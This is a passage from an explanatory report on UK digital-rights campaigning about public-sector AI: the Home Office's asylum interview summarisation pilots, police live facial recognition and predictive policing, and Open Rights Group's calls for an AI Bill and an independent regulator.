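A claimant could argue that the official had only approved what the summary implied, but would struggle to prove it without knowing that the Home Office had used ACS or what the summary contained. The law's reference to profiling would not help much either, because ACS condenses what a person said and is not meant to predict anything about them. This example supports ORG's demand for safeguards on partly automated decisions.

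### What the Home Office has withheld

The Home Office completed data protection and equality assessments for the pilots, but in July 2025 it refused to publish them, arguing that the tools were at an early stage. It also withheld the prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to summarise an interview, because of concerns about cyber security and abuse. The lawyers found this hard to understand. Someone who knew the prompt might try to tailor their answers to it, but the Home Office could at least publish the kinds of facts the model looks for.

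ORG made its own request in October 2025 and received a reply in February 2026, after complaining to the ICO. The reply contained little of substance. The Home Office refused to identify the training data because it belonged to the companies that made the models.

In another case, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO decided on 8 June that the Home Office could refuse a request for information about the evaluation of the pilots. The ICO accepted two exemptions, one for the formulation of government policy and one for information that others had provided in confidence. The ruling makes it harder for outsiders to check the pilot results, but the ICO did not decide whether the tools are lawful or whether claimants may see their own summaries.

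In its June briefing, ORG called on the government to suspend both tools immediately, publish the full assessments and provide remedies for people already affected. It also wanted the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration to investigate, and ministers to consult civil society before using AI in the asylum system again. The case for suspension is much stronger for ACS than for APS. Even for ACS, a simpler step would remove much of the unfairness. The Home Office could, at little cost, give claimants the summary along with the transcript and recording it already makes available.

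### Eight proposals, applied to ACS

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a report written for ORG, makes eight proposals for all public sector AI. Under these proposals, the state and its suppliers would do the work of finding problems, rather than members of the public.

Before using a system, a public body would have to assess it against equality law, data protection law and the relevant human rights. The Home Office had already made the first two assessments for the ACS pilot, so the main addition would be a study of the risk of returning someone to torture. Publishing the assessments would help outsiders most, but Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks for this only "ideally". Each system would also need authorisation for a specific use. ACS could keep summarising interviews, but the Home Office would need new approval to use it to rate claimants' credibility or draft refusals.

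Regular audits would probably improve ACS the most. An auditor could compare a sample of live summaries with the transcripts to measure how many faulty ones reach officials. The Home Office now has an internal inbox, whereas mandatory incident reporting would put serious failures on record, possibly in a public register. Under a sunset clause, approval for a high-risk system would expire unless the authorities renewed it. The Home Office's own evaluation recommended a full study of the tools after deployment, and an expiry date would give the department a reason to finish one.

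The proposals on procurement and open-source software would help public bodies keep their data and logs, replace one supplier's model with another's, and develop systems they could inspect. The Home Office could then change the model behind ACS more easily, though an open-source model could still omit the contents of page 31 from its summary.

Finally, as part of its wider call for an AI Bill, ORG wants the government to create an independent authority, answerable to Parliament, that would enforce the rules and could block a system. The Chief Inspector can only make recommendations, whereas this authority might have refused to let ACS launch until the Home Office set an acceptable error rate.

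None of the eight proposals would show claimants their summaries, and on this point the legal opinion offers them more. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that notifying people about AI does little to relieve them of the burden of challenging it. That is often true, but asylum claimants know their own stories better than any auditor, and an audit of a sample would not correct most individual files.

The report also contains a test that might have stopped ACS. It sorts tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Asylum accounts vary greatly and errors can be serious, which would put ACS in the group where Mackenzie-Gray Scott considers AI unjustifiable. The Home Office could reply that summarising is a routine task even if the accounts differ. Mackenzie-Gray Scott is also wary of using AI for routine tasks when rights are at stake, because people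 stop checking a tool that is usually right. But the test does not account for how often humans make the same mistakes, and an official reading 50 pages unaided will also miss things.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests public discussion of a possible ban on public sector systems whose engineers cannot explain how or why an error arose. Applied strictly, the ban would probably exclude every large language model from government, even for minor office work.

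### American suppliers and the promised savings

ORG also objects to how the government buys AI. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts over 1,500 public sector AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and lists partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Palantir. The report warns that a few large American companies can lock departments in, making it expensive to switch, while the United States uses economic pressure to protect them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has raised the same concern about lock-in. According to evidence to Parliament cited in the report, no mandatory procurement rules ensure that a planned use of AI respects human rights.

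The government responds that AI could help save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. Killock replied in Open Rights Group's press release that the efficiency claims were "likely to prove exaggerated". Mackenzie-Gray Scott points to the Department for Business and Trade's trial of Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, which found no evidence of improved productivity. The report also cites a study in which experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That study tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools.

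The asylum pilots found time savings, but the Home Office said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. Neither these pilots nor the Copilot trial can establish what AI would save across the public sector. If the government achieved a tenth of its lower estimate, it would save £4.5 billion a year, more than the reported value of all the contracts combined.

ORG's argument about control applies even if the savings are large. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o or changed its terms, the Home Office would have to move both asylum tools to another model and retest them while tens of thousands of people waited for a decision.

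## Facial recognition, crime prediction and the call for an AI Bill

ORG thinks some uses of AI should be illegal however well an official supervises them, especially facial recognition cameras that scan crowds and software meant to predict crime. The government instead plans a law that would let the police keep using these cameras, and has put off the AI Bill that ORG wants.

### Bans, moratoriums and regulated use

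ORG has at different times supported banning live facial recognition, placing a moratorium on it, and allowing it under regulation. The technology uses cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compares them with a watchlist. A moratorium would stop its use until something changes, for example until Parliament passes a law. Regulation would let it continue under conditions, such as a judge's approval.

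| | Campaign page | September 2026 petition | Joint letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Moratorium | Ban on mass capture of faces | Regulation across the UK and a stop in Scotland (2024); a halt in Nottinghamshire (2026) |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban | No specific demand |
| Biometric categorisation | No specific demand | Ban | No specific demand |
| Social scoring | No specific demand | Ban | No specific demand |

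Open Rights Group's campaign page, *End Pre-Crime*, lists facial recognition among several "flawed technologies" and calls for a moratorium on police technology that amplifies oppression. The petition is stricter and would also ban biometric categorisation (inferring sensitive traits such as ethnicity or religion from someone's face or body) and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result). Open Rights Group gives no British example of either.

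ORG's demands vary partly with who receives them. A police force cannot change the law, so ORG and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police only to halt its planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). But two letters that Killock signed in the same week of July 2024, both reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2024), made different demands even though both went to ministers. He and eight other campaigners asked the Scottish government to stop Police Scotland's plans, but asked Westminster only for "proper regulation".

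The letter to Westminster held up the EU's AI Act as an example. That Act lets police use live facial recognition for the most serious crimes with prior approval, so ORG's director seems to have asked for less than the ban sought by the petition two years later. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, coordinated both letters, so the wording may have been a compromise, and ORG may have hardened its view since.

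The petition also calls for a ban on AI that makes decisions about people in asylum, welfare, policing and essential public services. ORG does not explain whether this means only decisions made entirely by software or also those where software influences an official. The narrower ban would modestly extend the existing one for special category data, while the broader ban would cover the asylum tools and much else. Elsewhere, the petition asks for the power to challenge automated decisions, which people would need only if some remained legal.

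### The case against scanning crowds

Live facial recognition has to scan everyone in view to find the people police are looking for. Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 scans, according to a Guardian report cited in Statewatch's *England*. In the 2024 letters, the campaigners compared this to an identity check on every passer-by and argued that police should suspect someone before putting them under surveillance.

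Ed Bridges, now a member of ORG's board, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras covered him in Cardiff while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

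But the judges rejected Bridges's claim that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect on him negligible, and did not think it was any more serious because the cameras had also scanned many other people. The ruling therefore left police free to use the technology once they had better rules.

Campaigners also objected that the legal basis was weak, writing in 2024 that no British law mentioned facial recognition, although Parliament had passed detailed rules for DNA and fingerprints. In 2026 a court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police (the Met) from Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, who said the cameras had misidentified him. They had argued that the technology was racially biased and that police used it arbitrarily, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. The ruling makes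 it harder to claim that the police are breaking the law, but campaigners can still object on democratic grounds, because a court can find a practice lawful even if Parliament has never voted on it.

ORG's remaining objection is that the technology reproduces bias in police records. Watchlists generally use custody photographs, so a group that police arrest more often will probably appear on them more often. The software can also add errors. It alerts officers when the similarity score for a possible match passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, and the balance can differ by race. Essex Police suspended its cameras in March 2026 over accuracy and bias risks, Computer Weekly reported.

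Campaigners and police can quote very different error rates for the same facial recognition system, both of them true, because one can be a share of alerts and the other a share of everyone scanned. Suppose a system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. If it scans 1.7 million people, as the Met did in the first four months of 2026, it will produce about 170 false alerts. If it also finds 170 wanted people, the police can call it 99.99 per cent accurate even though half its alerts are wrong.

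The letter to Scotland put the share of incorrect matches at 75 per cent for the Met and South Wales Police combined. That figure covered the whole period since the trials began in 2016, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of current software. The letter also described a false alert after which plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old Black schoolboy and scanned his fingerprints before letting him go.

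A different technique, retrospective facial recognition, searches stored photographs for someone who appears in an image from a crime. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) described the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary more than 100 miles away. Police came to his home, so the arrest probably didn't involve a street camera. ORG's proposed ban on capturing faces "en masse" might not prevent such a case.

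### The case for the cameras

The Met credits live facial recognition with 2,100 arrests since 2024, including 100 of sex offenders. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or nearly one a day, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The suspects included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Statewatch reports only 44 arrests in London for the first four months of 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Met's and may cover something narrower.

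These are serious benefits. Someone wanted for rape may avoid the police for years, and officers cannot memorise thousands of faces. An officer looks at each alert before deciding whether to stop anyone. Most passers-by produce no match and never learn that they were scanned.

The Home Office also credits the cameras with helping police to manage registered sex offenders. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the cameras to stop 86 offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Many people would accept the other 79 stops, which led to no arrest, as part of monitoring sex offenders, but they show that police now use the technology for much more than finding fugitives.

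The evidence on crime itself is weaker. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21 per cent. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

Many people outside the police also favour regulated use over a ban. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported responsible police use with effective safeguards. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, proposed independent authorisation for the deployments that most need scrutiny. Even the civil liberties group Liberty, which supported Bridges in court, recommended a model inspired by the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* criticised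 that Act's safeguards as vague and easy to get around, and called for at least a halt until auditors had examined police forces' data protection and privacy practices.

### The government's facial recognition law

The Home Office consulted on police use of facial recognition and similar tools from 4 December 2025 to February 2026. Ministers published their plans on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. A new law would require police to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence. The framework would also cover other public bodies, require independent testing for bias, and add codes of practice for police and for businesses such as shops.

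A single watchdog would take over and expand existing oversight roles. At least five bodies now share the work, including the ICO and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology.

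The plan would fix part of the legal problem that campaigners identified, and the Home Office now accepts that the current rules are a patchwork. But the main limit on deployments looks loose, because police could use the cameras when they believed that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is true of almost any busy high street. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He named the forthcoming Police Reform Bill as the means of legislating.

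When the consultation began, Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office expected new legislation to take about two years. Meanwhile, the department has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and 13 forces in England and Wales use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation*. The best argument for a moratorium is that forces will have bought equipment and built routines around it by the time Parliament votes, and MPs may then find it much harder to refuse.

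ORG has said little publicly about the plan. Its list of publications contains no submission to the consultation, and ORG does not appear to have responded to the November proposals. The joint letter it published four weeks later does not mention them. This is surprising for a group that wants to ban the technology, but other campaigners made detailed submissions and ORG may have left the work to them.

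### Predicting crime, and the letter to Manchester

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. ORG argues that the forecasts reproduce the patterns of past policing. For example, suppose two housing estates each have 100 drug offences a year, but police patrol one heavily and record 30 offences there and only 10 on the other. A program that learns from these records will rate the first estate three times as risky. Police will then send more patrols there, which will record more offences.

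The problem is smaller for crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary, because those records depend less on where officers patrol. Police also have to decide where to patrol, and an officer's hunch can contain the same bias but can't be tested. ORG has a good case for independent testing of software that predicts where crime will happen, but a weaker one for banning all of it.

Predictions about individuals are more troubling. In a May 2025 post, ORG objected to a government project that used data on hundreds of thousands of people to try to predict who might kill. Only a few hundred people commit a homicide in England and Wales each year, so nearly everyone such a program flagged would never kill anyone. If officials treated them as dangerous, those people would suffer for a crime they had not committed.

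But the petition would ban any AI that assesses a person's "risk" of criminal behaviour. That could include software that helps police decide which victims of domestic abuse need protection most urgently. A narrower ban, on using predictions to justify stopping or punishing someone, would meet much of ORG's objection while allowing tools that direct help to people in danger.

ORG had already raised the consequences of such labels when it and 14 other organisations wrote to Burnham, as mayor of Greater Manchester, about the "Manchester 10" (Open Rights Group, 2023). A court had convicted these young Black men of conspiracy after a friend's murder, and prosecutors had relied heavily on a Telegram group chat. According to the letter, only two of the ten had been involved in any violence.

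The signatories objected to police treating messages and drill music, a style of rap, as evidence of gang membership. They also warned that police could share the names of people on a gangs database, even those with no conviction, with people who decide on housing, benefits, jobs and education. JUSTICE (2022), a legal reform group, had reported that about 89 per cent of the people on Greater Manchester Police's gang unit list were from Black, Brown and other minority backgrounds. People from these backgrounds would therefore bear most of the harm if the list was inaccurate, though the figure alone does not prove that the list was biased.

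That May, Burnham replied that he had asked the chief constable to review how the force gathered evidence in such cases, according to Open Rights Group's *Manchester 10*. ORG also asked that the review cover digital evidence, and that the force disclose how it used material from social media and which risk factors fed into its gangs database. Little of this concerned AI, but it shows why ORG distrusts predictive software, since a program that learns from a list of supposed gang members will inherit its mistakes.

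### From existing regulators to an AI Bill

The Conservative government set out a "pro-innovation" plan for AI in July 2022 and developed it in a March 2023 white paper, a formal policy proposal. The government would ask existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields instead of creating a new regulator. ORG responded to the first version in 2022. In 2023 it joined around 30 organisations in backing the rival Alternative AI White Paper, according to Public Law Project's *Government behind the curve on AI risks*.

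Their joint statement appears in Statewatch's *UK government's AI plans must uphold fundamental rights and democratic values*. The signatories argued that existing regulators lacked legal powers and money, which is consistent with ORG's later complaints about weak enforcement by the ICO. They asked for an independent expert regulator that could audit public bodies' automated tools without waiting for a complaint, and for a ban on uses of AI that threatened fundamental rights.

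Regulators have since confirmed part of this. Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry that they could act only on how organisations used AI and had no power to approve or refuse new products, Computer Weekly reported. If hospitals, banks and police forces all use a faulty model, several regulators may each see part of the problem, but none can stop the model at its source.

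Supporters of the existing approach reply that sector regulators know their fields. A medicines regulator understands how an error in a diagnostic tool can affect a patient, while a general AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and policing. A general law could also impose the same paperwork on a hospital scheduling tool as on a police database, and delay useful products. These are good reasons to keep the sector regulators, but they leave open who should examine a general-purpose model before thousands of organisations adopt it. A small central body with power over developers could do that and leave the rest to the sector regulators.

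During the inquiry, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which nobody would sell without a dedicated regulator. The comparison supports checks before release, but it also helps the other side, because medicines regulators are specialists and a drug has far fewer uses than a language model.

### The five demands and the JCHR report

The inquiry belonged to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), a committee of MPs and peers from several parties. On 14 September 2026 it published its findings in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI Bill and gave the government two months to reply. The deadline passed without an answer. ORG and nine other signatories then wrote to Burnham, by now prime minister, in the letter that Open Rights Group published on 1 December. They asked for a Bill that would:

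1. place legal duties on everyone involved in developing and using AI;
2. prohibit AI that is "fundamentally incompatible with human rights";
3. guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money;
4. ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights;
5. contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The signatories and the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) largely agree on duties and the regulator. The committee thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that used their systems, and wanted whoever could best prevent harm to have the duty to do so. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single statutory AI body that could write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

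They are further apart on bans. The JCHR also wanted to prohibit some uses of AI outright, and suggested subliminal techniques and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, but it left the details to a public consultation. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee's 20 recommendations included a ban on inferring people's emotions. The committee listed scanning faces in public without consent among the harms it had heard about, which falls short of the petition's demand to ban mass facial recognition. The December letter names no technology.

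The JCHR also put more weight on proportionality. It wanted lighter rules for low-risk AI, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and no unjustified burdens on business. The letter's demand for no harmful exemptions could fit with this, since lighter rules for a spam filter would not endanger anyone's rights. Conflict is more likely over policing and national security, where governments usually insist on exemptions.

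The letter's demands are in tension over national security. The Council of Europe convention, which Britain signed in 2024, does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect national security, so Britain could ratify it and still exempt them. The convention would still cover ordinary policing. Ministers ratify treaties themselves after putting them before Parliament, so they do not need to wait for an AI Bill.

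### Burnham's answer

On 30 November 2026, the day before ORG published the letter, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he thought international principles should come before a dedicated British Bill.

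There is a reasonable case for that order, because the largest developers work across borders and could release products elsewhere first if British law differed from everyone else's. Technology companies told the JCHR in February that they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

But most of what ORG complains about happens within Britain, under ministers' control. Ministers can set rules for the Home Office's asylum tools or a police force's cameras without agreement from other countries, and their facial recognition plan shows that they can legislate for one technology at a time. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government has also struggled to agree on which risks its rules should address.

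Parliament is also pressing ministers on the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any statutory power to inspect or stop such models. ORG has said much less about the dangers of these models. Its petition, campaign page and December letter contain no position on superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). ORG argues for duties on developers and a strong regulator because of the harm AI can already do to claimants, suspects and passers-by, though these measures could also help with the risks from more advanced systems.
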